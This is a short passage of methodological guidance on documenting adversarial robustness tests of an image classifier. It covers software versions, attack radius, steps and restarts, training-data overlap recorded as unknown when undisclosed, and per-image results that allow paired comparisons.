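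The tester should record software versions because the same attack can give very different results in different libraries. For an attack, the tester should also report the radius and the number of steps and restarts. The entry on training data has to cover both the photographs and the kinds of damage that appear in both the training data and the test. If the developer won't disclose the training data, the tester should record the overlap as unknown instead of leaving the entry blank.

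Publishing the result for every test image, with an identifier for its seed image and site, also lets other testers calculate paired comparisons with a new classifier without rerunning the old one.
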